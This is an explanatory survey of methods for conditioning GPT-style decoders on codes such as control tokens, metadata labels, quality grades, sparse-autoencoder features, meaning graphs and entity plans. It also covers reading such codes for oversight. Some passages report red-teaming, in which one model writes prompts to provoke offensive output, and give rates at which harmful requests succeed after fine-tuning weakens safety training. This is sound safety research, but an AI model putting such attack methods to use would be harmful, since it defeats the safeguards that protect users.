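# Conditioning GPT-style language models on symbolic and structured codes: methods, steering and oversight

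## How a decoder can depend on something other than text

A GPT-style language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, writes text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from the text before it. For about a decade, researchers have also built text generators that take a second input that isn't running text, such as a label for the mood of a review, the parse tree of a sentence, or an entry from a list that the network learned in training. This input is called a code, and the network that writes the text is called the decoder. People who want to steer a model hope to change its text by changing the code, and those who want to oversee it hope to read the code and learn what shaped the text.

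### The ordinary decoder

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the unit is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the prediction is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gives "all", the next round puts 0.77 on "the". Writing $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, the model computes

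$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the probability of a whole text is the product of these terms.

The network that produces the probabilities is usually a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe a "residual stream" for each token, in which the token's vector moves up through the stack and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output back. The vectors at any point inside the network are called its activations. At the top, an output layer converts the latest token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

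Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" has to pick up something from "chicken". Each position $i$ therefore produces a query vector $q_i$, and each position $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The layer scores every pair by how well query and key match, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

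$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The condition $j \le i$ keeps a decoder from using tokens that it has not yet written.

In cross-attention, the queries come from the text being written, and the keys and values come from another source. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used cross-attention for translation. An encoder network processed the source sentence, and the decoder used its queries to search the encoder's output. GPT-style models dropped both the encoder and cross-attention, so anyone who wants to give them a code has to add a way to feed it in.

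### A second input

With a code $z$ the decoder computes

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z).$$

The ordinary model comes back when one averages over the values that $z$ might have, each weighted by how probable it is given the text so far:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z).$$

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, apply the same identity to whole responses. They split a trained model that solves problems by several strategies into a "router" and a "generator". The router maps the problem to a distribution over values of $z$, and the generator writes the solution given the problem and one such value. The generator's distribution over solutions, averaged over the router's choices of $z$, should match the original model's.

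The identity still holds if the decoder gives the same predictions for every value of $z$. A decoder that ignores its code can therefore fit the data perfectly, so fitting the data is no evidence that the decoder uses the code. Altabaa and Lafferty build their paper around this problem.

### A coin and its copies

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, has a toy example that puts numbers on the difference. Toss a fair coin and hide the result $Z$, which is 1 or 0. Then write a string of bits, each a copy of $Z$ except that an error flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. For a model that has $Z$ as an input, the next bit is easy:

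$$P(X_{t+1}=1 \mid Z=z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,z + \varepsilon\,(1-z).$$

The paper prints this with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ swapped. With a 10% error rate and $Z = 1$, the probability of a 1 is 0.9 at every step, whatever the earlier bits were.

Now take $Z$ away, and suppose that the string so far is 1, 1, 0. If $Z$ was 1, this string had probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If $Z$ was 0, it had probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The coin was fair, so the probability that $Z = 1$ is now 0.081 / 0.090 = 0.9. The best available prediction averages the two cases, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, and gives the next 1 a probability of 0.82. For a string of $t$ bits with $k$ ones, the general rule without $Z$ is

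$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^{k+1}\varepsilon^{\,t-k} + \varepsilon^{\,k+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{t-k}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{k}\varepsilon^{\,t-k} + \varepsilon^{\,k}(1-\varepsilon)^{t-k}},$$

which is a lot of machinery for copying a bit.

In principle the model without $Z$ loses nothing, because any distribution over strings factors into next-token predictions. Fleuret objects that this model uses capacity to keep a running estimate of something a single input could have settled, and that an early error can distort its later predictions. Suppose the first bit comes out as 0. The model without $Z$ now gives a probability of 0.18 that the next bit is 1, and the rest of the string will probably be mostly 0s. A model with $Z$ fixed at 1 still gives 0.9. Fleuret adds that any useful concept appears in the plain model only as a by-product of fitting the training text, and suspects that this makes the model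 weaker on unfamiliar input.

His more natural example is a model of film reviews, half of them favourable and half hostile. A plain decoder would write both kinds well, but the verdict would depend on which words it happened to sample first, not on a separate step in its computation. One random bit, fixed before the first word, could determine the verdict instead.

The coin example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because $Z$ really exists, has two values, and accounts for everything the bits have in common. Nobody can identify such a variable behind ordinary prose. But the example does show what it means to *set* a code. After 1, 1, 0, the evidence favours $Z = 1$ by nine to one. If a person then sets $Z$ to 0, the probability that the next bit is 1 drops from 0.82 to 0.1, because the chosen value replaces the estimate.

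### What codes are made of and who sets them

People choose the meanings of some codes, while other codes acquire their meanings through training. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) combines both kinds in a recurrent network that predates GPT. Its structured code $c$ has designated entries for sentiment and tense, and labelled examples tie each entry to its meaning. Its unstructured code $z$ is a vector that holds whatever else the model needs to rebuild a sentence. Hu and colleagues also trained the generator so that the contents of $z$ stayed recoverable from the finished sentence, because they reasoned that changing the sentiment might otherwise change unrelated properties. A code like $c$ is interpretable from the start but covers only what someone thought to label, whereas a code like $z$ may capture properties nobody thought of, which people then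 have to identify.

The form of a code is a separate matter from its origin. The simplest is a label, one item from a fixed list. Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer-based Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Controllable Story Generation*, compress a whole story into a single vector and feed it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A code can also be a graph: *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) supplies a decoder with parse trees, which show how words group into phrases. It can be a set, such as the concepts present in a passage, in no particular order. And it can be a sequence. *MELD* (2026), a model that generates speech from text, picks a fresh code $z_t$ from a list of $K$ entries for every short slice of sound $x_t$:

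$$p(x_t, z_t \mid x_{<t}, y) = p(x_t \mid z_t, x_{<t}, y)\; p(z_t \mid x_{<t}, y),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sound so far and $y$ is the text to speak.

At generation time, the code's value can come from the user, the model or chance. In the model of Hu and colleagues, the user sets it, for example by asking for a positive sentence in the past tense. In *MELD*, and in the router of Altabaa and Lafferty, the model computes a distribution over codes and the program draws from it. In Fleuret's model the value is drawn uniformly at random, regardless of the text, and any meaning it has comes from training. The source of the value affects what an overseer can learn from it. A code that the user sets is an instruction. An overseer might learn something that was not in the prompt from a code that the model picks, since such a code is closer to a plan. A random draw reveals no preference of the model's,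 though its value may still help to explain the text that followed.

### Where the code gets in

The lowest level at which a decoder can receive a code $z$ is the input. Altabaa and Lafferty project $z$ to the size of an embedding and insert it as a pseudo-token, a position in the sequence that corresponds to no word. Later tokens can attend to it exactly as they attend to words. Fang and colleagues instead add $z$ to the embedding of every token, so each position has the code from the start and doesn't need attention to retrieve it.

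They also try a route through the attention layers. A linear map turns $z$ into a separate vector for each layer, and each layer places its vector as one more row on top of the keys and values that it computes from the text:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V', \qquad K' = \begin{pmatrix} z_K \\ K \end{pmatrix}, \quad V' = \begin{pmatrix} z_V \\ V \end{pmatrix}.$$

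Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked queries, keys and values of the text. The code competes with the words for attention at every layer, but it has no residual stream for the layers to update.

With cross-attention, the decoder reads the code in a separate attention step. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) tests both this method and the extra keys and values in decoders whose original weights stay fixed. In the cross-attention version, a new layer after each self-attention block queries a bank of stored vectors, multiplies the result by a learned number $\beta$, and adds it to the text's activations. $\beta$ starts at zero, so the new layers don't change the model's output at the start of training. Encoder–decoder models don't need new layers because they already have cross-attention. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) sends learned discrete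 codes through the existing cross-attention in Google's T5.

Many of these inserted layers carry a gate, a learned valve on how much of the code gets through. *Structure-augmented LLMs for High-Level Synthesis Pragma Optimization* (2026) has a clear version. Its task is to choose the compiler directives that govern how a program becomes a hardware circuit, and its code is a graph. If $H$ holds the activations of the text and $A$ the result of cross-attention to the graph, the layer outputs

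$$H' = \gamma \odot A + (1-\gamma) \odot H ,$$

where the network computes $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, afresh from $H$ and $A$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $\gamma = 0$ the graph has no effect. The paper counts this as a virtue, because the network can disregard an unhelpful graph and training stays stable. For someone who sets a code in order to control the model it is a drawback, since the same valve can shut out an instruction. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention* gives each attention head a gate of its own, and adds a mask that hides any phrase ending beyond the current token, so that the tree does not leak words still to be written.

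The last place $z$ can enter the decoder is just below the softmax. Fang and colleagues turn $z$ into one number per vocabulary item and add these numbers to the decoder's scores. This takes little computation, but it is crude because the same $z$ adds the same numbers at every position. It multiplies the odds of "delicious" against "awful" by a fixed factor, whether the sentence is about food or parking. Codes that enter at lower layers can interact with the context. The choice of layer is still a compromise, and Fleuret injects his code halfway up the stack because he reasons that a later entry would leave the decoder too few layers to process it.

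### Neighbouring methods

Prompting also conditions a model, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as plain next-token prediction with a chosen beginning. The prompt is part of $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, so it shares a channel with all the other text, including whatever a user or a web page adds later. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) point to two further limits. Natural language is poorly suited to specifying *how* formal or *how* childlike a text should be, and a request not to mention cats can make cats more likely. A recent design, *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026), feeds the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes, into a frozen decoder through dedicated cross-attention layers, so ordinary text takes the kind of route one would build for a code.

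Another family of methods leaves the decoder alone and adjusts its output. Dekoninck and colleagues trace many of these to Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{text} \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \text{text})\,P(\text{text}),$$

where $a$ is a wanted attribute and a separate classifier estimates $P(a \mid \text{text})$. The coin shows how well this can work. After 1, 1, 0 the plain model gives the next 1 a probability of 0.82 and the next 0 a probability of 0.18. A perfect classifier for $Z = 1$ would score the extended strings at about 0.988 and 0.5. Multiply, and the results are 0.81 and 0.09; rescale them to sum to one, and the chance of a 1 is 0.9, just what the model with $Z$ as an input predicts.

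With an ideal classifier the two approaches agree, but this kind of guidance keeps the dependence on $a$ outside the decoder, whose activations depend on $a$ only through the words already written. In practice, running a classifier on every candidate token takes too much compute, so Dekoninck and colleagues run it only on the few most likely ones. Many methods also raise the classifier's term to a power $\lambda$ to strengthen its effect, and the product is then no longer a probability in Bayes' sense. Dekoninck and colleagues prefer to define the target as a weighted combination of models. One of their examples takes a model prompted to write for children, subtracts 0.6 times a model prompted to write for adults, and adds a classifier for formality.

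Grammar-constrained decoding also works on the output, but uses a hard rule instead of a classifier. At each step, a program assigns zero probability to every token that would break a given grammar, such as the syntax of a data format, and rescales the rest. This guarantees that the result is well formed, but does not determine which of the permitted texts the model produces.

In activation steering, a researcher picks a vector $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$ while the model runs, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$. This is mathematically similar to adding a code to the embeddings. Unlike a code input, which the decoder receives throughout training, $v$ was never an input during training.

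Good candidates for $v$ often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i , \qquad \text{with nearly all } f_i = 0 .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and each direction $d_i$, with its strength $f_i$, is an SAE feature. People name a feature by examining the texts on which it is active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and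 asked the model about its physical form, the model's answer was that it was the bridge.

That experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, since activations of ten times the maximum never occur in normal use. Researchers read an SAE feature out of a trained model and can then adjust its strength. The feature becomes a code in the full sense only if someone builds a decoder that takes it as an input.

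### Control and record

Altabaa and Lafferty hope to turn a model's hidden strategies into "an explicit object of analysis and intervention". The wider case for codes rests on the same two benefits. If a code is readable and the decoder depends on it, then setting the code controls the text, and reading the code gives a record of what shaped the text. Altabaa and Lafferty leave the applications to future work, but they specify two requirements for a useful code. Changing $z$ on a fixed problem should change the strategy, and a given value of $z$ should mean the same strategy on other problems. A code can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, entry 7 might produce a proof by induction on one problem and a proof by contradiction on the next. Every change to the code could still have an effect, but an auditor could not tell from a log of codes which strategies the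 model had used.

Using the code as a record also raises a problem that using it for control does not. In the coin example, the earlier bits are irrelevant once $Z$ is known, so $Z$ accounts for everything the bits share. A decoder, however, always has the earlier text as well as the code. After three favourable sentences about a film, the fourth may be favourable because of the code or because of those three sentences, and the log would read "positive" in either case.

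## Labels attached to training text

The simplest way to give a decoder a code is to put a label in front of each training text and train the decoder on the label and text together. The label might name the text's source or quality. Researchers call such a label a control code. This method requires no change to the network.

During training, the label describes a text that already exists. A text marked "Reviews" is more likely to open with a star rating than with "Once upon a time", so a decoder that uses the label predicts better. For a text $x$ with label $c$, training minimises the loss

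$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c),$$

and the decoder can lower it by letting its predictions depend on $c$. At generation time there is no text yet. The user supplies "Reviews", and the decoder continues with the kind of text that followed this label in training. The description has become an instruction, although the network processes it exactly as before.

The label matters most at the start of a document, when the decoder has no earlier text to use. The decoder can soon infer the source from ordinary text, just as the hidden coin can be inferred from the bits, so training on the later parts of a long document does little to teach it to use the label.

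### Codes from the structure of the data

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a decoder with 1.63 billion parameters, then the largest publicly released language model, on 140 GB of labelled text. Labelling that much text by hand was infeasible, so they took the codes from structure already in the data. Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums all supplied codes. The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with its source's code, so that every token was close to its code.

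The same prompt leads to different texts under different codes. Given "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and a satisfied customer's review under the code for reviews. Users can add further codes to narrow the result, for example "Reviews" followed by a rating of 1.0. Many web pages in the training data began with their own addresses, so a made-up address also works as a code. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the year was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and May when it was 2018.

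Because the model gives $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text under each code, Bayes' rule can turn it around and rank the likely sources of a given text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

If the prior $p(c)$ follows each source's actual share of the training data, the largest sources rank first too often, so Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior. The model then ranked a legal advice forum first for a complaint about unpaid rent. Small edits can change the ranking, however. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, and without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking measures which source a text resembles, not whether the text is true.

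Their evidence for control consists of printed samples. They didn't measure how often a code produced the text that a user would expect.

### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower use of labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They wanted a model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. They used a reward function to score each segment of the training data, such as a sentence or a line of code. They put a "good" token before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then started the model with "good" when generating text. Labelling each segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, perhaps because the model gets a new label before the text makes the old one redundant.

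They ran three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. Korbak and colleagues compared the labels with ordinary training and with four other methods:

- filtering, which drops documents whose average score is too low;
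- unlikelihood training, which pushes down the probability of tokens in bad segments;
- two methods that give each segment a weight according to its reward.

For offensive language, the average toxicity score of 4,096 generated samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels, about a thirteenth as high. No other method reduced unwanted output more than labels did, except filtering on the PEP8 task. But the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the samples, so an insult it fails to detect would count as good in both.

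The effect of labels on capability depended on the task. Models trained with labels were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and roughly matched them on language understanding after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They were worse at writing working code. Filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training on code, and only when the model had 100 attempts per problem. Korbak and colleagues also compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, and found that training with labels made the predictions modestly less similar to GPT-3's. In the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak conjectures that this is because GPT-3's text contains no "good" or "bad" tokens, which makes it unlike the text the labelled models were trained on.

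For the adversarial test, another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts intended to provoke bad output. In each round it wrote 20 new prompts, using examples chosen to favour those that had worked best so far. After ten rounds, the models with labels still did up to ten times better than ordinary models on offensive language and personal information. But the scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off, so a determined adversary could still get bad text despite a "good" label at the start.

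The decoder learned to predict the control tokens as well as the words, so it could generate the "bad" token partway through a text and continue in keeping with that label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* describes preventing this on the two natural-language tasks by setting the probability of both control tokens to zero during generation.

### Why not delete the bad text?

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, labelling bad text would have nearly the same effect as deleting it, since text conditioned on "good" has roughly the distribution of a corpus without the bad parts. With finite data, the two differ because deletion also removes useful material. A hostile forum post still contains grammar and facts, and a document with several offensive sentences usually has harmless ones too. Korbak and colleagues had to repeat the remaining documents several times to train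 their filtered models on the same number of tokens, and these models lost the most capability on two of the three tasks. Segment labels also let the decoder train on good sentences that follow bad ones, as it must write when a user's prompt is offensive.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested deletion more directly in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the model had gone through safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% with unfiltered web data and rose to 43.8% with only the safest documents. They think it rose because the model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. Rewriting unsafe documents with explanatory context brought the rate down to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and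 adding educational texts about ethics brought it to 20.0%. The full set of methods, which also included labels, brought it to 8.4%.

Their label is a single "potentially unsafe" token that the model predicts, rather than a control code that someone sets at generation time. They insert it at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the sequence length, and never in safe text. During generation, a search procedure extends several candidate continuations by one token, then uses the model as its own classifier by checking the probability it assigns to the warning token coming next. The procedure discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

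Labels may not be enough for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because the knowledge stays in the model, where an attacker may find another way to reach it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, cite work in which O'Brien and colleagues remove such knowledge from the training data to make a model more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. The case for labels is stronger for offensive language, because a model can piece it together from ordinary words even if it is removed from the training data.

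### Graded attributes

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes finer distinctions than two labels allow, grading every response from 0 to 9 on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, toxicity, violence, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. The grades are written as text before the response, and a user can change any of them when asking a question. Dong and colleagues presented this as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, and it typically compresses all of those preferences into a single score.

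The method has four steps. First, a model learns to predict the seven grades from about 49,000 conversations that people had rated. Then it grades those conversations and about 349,000 more. Next, a second model learns to write responses given a prompt and grades. Finally, the second model answers prompts with quality set to 9, the first model grades the answers, and the second model trains again on the graded answers. Each answer is labelled with the grades it received, not the ones requested, so the label is correct even if the answer missed its target.

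The 43-billion-parameter version of SteerLM scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total on 80 questions judged by GPT-4, while an open model trained with RLHF scored 94.2%. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the test fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. It therefore measured how good the best setting is, but not whether humour at 7 produces funnier answers than humour at 3, which is the question that matters for control. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM has no step that enforces a match between the requested grades and the response. Its revised method samples several responses and applies Bayes' rule during training, whereas the classifier methods apply it during generation. This training makes the model more likely to produce responses that a grader would give the requested grades.

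### Metadata that speeds up training

From 2025 on, researchers also became interested in labels because they make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, which puts each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text so that the model also works without a label. A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on the same data as the MeCo model averaged 55.7. The final phase was essential, because a model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3 when tested without them.

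The labels still steered the model after the plain phase. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with a trivia site's address as the label, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Replacing every domain name with a random string left the benchmark average unchanged at 56.7. Labels therefore don't need to be meaningful to make training more efficient, as long as they group related documents. Meaning matters a good deal for steering, because a user couldn't guess which random string stands for a quiz site.

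In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared kinds and positions of metadata in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An ordinary model averaged 46.7 on their nine benchmarks.

| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 types | 46.7 | 46.7 |
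| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The differences are small, but they amount to large savings in training tokens. With full addresses or two-digit quality scores in front of the text, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model's result at 100 billion. Coarse labels in front didn't help. A label after the text gives the model something extra to predict, but it can't guide the prediction of the text itself, because a decoder only uses earlier tokens. The best of these labels saved 20% of the tokens.

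Work from 2026 extends the idea to other labels and larger models. *MAPLE* (2026) labels text with its place of origin. One global model with these labels predicted text from every continent better than the same model without them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large production model, describes a readable header that lists content type, language, domain and source. The training loss at first included both the header and the text, and later only the text. Gao and colleagues excluded the label from the loss from the start because including it slightly hurt their results.

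*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again uses quality as the label. A judge model gives each document either one of five quality levels or a critique of one or two sentences, which is placed before the text. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with quality levels on its mathematics and code documents, averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without them. In further training of an existing model, the method reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used by the judge. Critiques did 2.6 points better on average than other forms of feedback. The method's advantage nearly vanished when no label was given at test time, unlike that of MeCo, which ends training with a phase of plain text.

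### Side effects, new combinations and late needs

A control code represents whatever distinguishes the texts that carried it, which may include features nobody intended. A user who chose the 4chan address for its informal tone would also get worse quiz answers. When Keskar and colleagues combined a diet forum's code with a translation prompt, the output stayed coherent over several lines, whereas the translation code alone produced unrelated lines. The translation data consisted of shuffled single sentences, so the model had learned to associate the code with unrelated sentences. Their five-star sample reviews are about hair products, while the one-star reviews are about a phone case and something that wouldn't hold a charge. Four samples are too few to establish a pattern, but if disappointed customers in the data wrote mostly about electronics, asking for a bad review would also make the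 model more likely to write about electronics.

One remedy is to label the side effect too. SteerLM has separate grades for humour and toxicity, so a user can raise the humour grade and keep the toxicity grade at zero. This works well only if the training data contains enough responses that are both funny and harmless.

A user may ask for a combination of labels and text that was absent from the training data. The training loss is averaged only over the pairs of label and text in the data, so the result depends on how the network happens to generalise. Sometimes it generalises well. Keskar and colleagues gave their model the code for a politics forum and a French opening, a pairing absent from the training data, and it wrote a French post about US immigration policy. In a broader test, Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each benchmark without trying out alternatives. The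 MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's hardly changed. The invented addresses consist of familiar words, which probably makes them an easy case. When Dong and colleagues generated new training data, they avoided the risk by sampling only combinations of grades that already occurred in their dataset. Labels that are useful separately may not help more when combined. When Fan and colleagues supplied the full web address and the quality score together, the early advantage disappeared by the end of training.

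Unanticipated needs are harder to meet with labels. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) criticised models like CTRL for being restricted to the codes in their dataset. Castillo and colleagues describe the same problem for pretraining in general, where people who pick a small set of labels and later want to steer along another dimension have to start over.

Adding labels during fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining with them, but it gives weaker control. In some runs, Korbak and colleagues added their two label tokens partway through training, to a model that had trained normally until then. On personal information, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The gap was wider under adversarial prompting, where a model with late labels did as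 badly after one round as a model with early labels did after ten. Maini and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the warning token was present from pretraining and about 30% when it appeared only in fine-tuning, although the second model also seems to have been trained without the rewritten data.

Critiques in ordinary language partly solve this problem, since a user can describe a new wish in words. But Cui and colleagues use critiques about matters such as style, expertise and accuracy, so a wish to avoid a certain political topic would be far from any critique the model saw in training. Castillo and colleagues instead replace the hand-picked labels with a vocabulary of hundreds of concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder, so a later need is less likely to fall outside the list.

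## Meaning graphs and content plans as conditions

A user with a control code can ask for a horror story but can't specify who chases whom. Specifying this requires a code with parts and relations between them. Researchers have conditioned models on graphs of a sentence's meaning, lists of the names a summary should mention, and lists of the questions it should answer. People can read such codes and edit one part at a time.

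### From a sentence to a graph

Linguists use semantic roles to describe who did what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" have different subjects, but in both the dog has the role of biter. A common notation writes ARG0 for the doer and ARG1 for the person or thing affected. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) joins such roles into a graph of the whole sentence, with concepts as nodes and labelled arrows for the roles and for other relations such as manner. In AMR's bracket notation, "The nurse wants to sleep" becomes

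```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (n / nurse)
   :ARG1 (s / sleep-01
            :ARG0 n))
```

Each opening bracket starts a node, the letter before the slash names it, and "01" picks one sense of the verb from a dictionary. The name `n` appears again in the last line because the same person wants and sleeps. Changing the concept at that node from nurse to pilot should produce "The pilot wants to sleep". Replacing only the final `n` with a new node, `(c / child)`, should produce "The nurse wants the child to sleep". This edit changes one position in the graph, and the decoder has to supply the new grammar.

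AMR leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so the same graph fits "The nurse wants to sleep" and "Some nurses wanted to sleep". *GPT-too* (Mager, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the original sentence was about doctors who gave a woman medication. From its graph, three systems wrote "the doctor gives", "doctors give" and "the doctor gave", and the graph has no information for choosing between them. A user who wants to control tense needs another code for it.

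### Flattening the graph for GPT-2

GPT-2 takes a sequence, so Mager and colleagues had to flatten their graphs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 36,521 pairs of graphs and sentences and compared three formats. Their illustration is a graph about recommending that someone advocate something vigorously:

- a bare list of concepts, `recommend advocate-01 it vigorous`;
- a path through the graph, `recommend :ARG1 advocate-01 :ARG1 it :manner vigorous`;
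- the full bracket notation.

The bare list loses every relation. The path keeps the relations' names but loses the brackets, so "vigorous" could describe either the advocating or the recommending. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. With the smallest GPT-2, it rose as the input kept more of the structure, from 9.5 for the list to 20.1 for the path and 22.4 for the brackets.

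Mager and colleagues also trained the model to predict the graph $a$ as well as the sentence $w$:

$$p(w, a) = \prod_j p(w_j \mid w_{<j}, a)\; \prod_i p(a_i \mid a_{<i}).$$

This raised BLEU from 25.7 to 30.4 in a larger GPT-2.

GPT-2 generated up to 15 sentences for each graph. To check their fidelity, a separate parser turned each sentence back into a graph, and a measure called Smatch compared the result with the original. Choosing sentences by this comparison raised the largest model's BLEU only from 32.5 to 33.0. The check also depends on the parser, which may misread a wrong sentence in a way that happens to match the graph.

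Three annotators then rated 51 sentences from 0 to 5. They gave 42% of the largest model's sentences a 4 or 5, compared with 20% for the best earlier system. But the scale measured grammar and clarity, so a clear sentence with the wrong meaning could still score well, and GPT-2 did write such sentences. In one original sentence, India and Israel were the only nations that had not signed a treaty but would qualify for admission to a group of nuclear exporters. In GPT-2's version, they were "eligible to admit to the nsg by proposing a treaty", and the round trip didn't remove the error. In another case, bacteria that scientists had studied for use in weapons became bacteria that a weapons programme had used.

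Two 2026 designs described earlier, the gated cross-attention to parse trees and the model that picks compiler directives, avoid flattening the structure by giving it a separate path into the decoder. Both still need a source for that structure. A program's structure follows from the rules of its programming language, but English has no such rules. Mager and colleagues used graphs that people had drawn by hand, which is slow work. With an automatic parser, every mistake creates a training pair whose graph and sentence disagree, and the decoder can then lower its loss by relying less on the graph.

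### Lists of names as plans

Plans for longer texts usually contain less detail. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, used entity chains, which list the names, dates and numbers of a summary in order. They trained encoder–decoder models to write the chain $c$ for a document $d$ first, and then the summary $s$:

$$p(c, s \mid d) = p(c \mid d)\; p(s \mid c, d).$$

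The decoder produces its own plan, but a person or a program can stop decoding after the plan, edit it and resume from the edited version.

For a football report, the model planned the chain "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and wrote that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. Neither "Liam" nor "two" was in the report. A program deleted both from the chain, and the decoder then wrote that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer". The new sentence drops the invented first name but adds the free transfer. Because that detail contains no name, date or number, checking the chain can't show whether the report supports it.

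The chain also doesn't specify how its items relate to each other. One article was about a warning from Lord Browne, the former head of BP. With the chain set to "Brent Crude | Unions", the decoder attributed the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions". It included both items but invented the relation between them, which a meaning graph would have specified.

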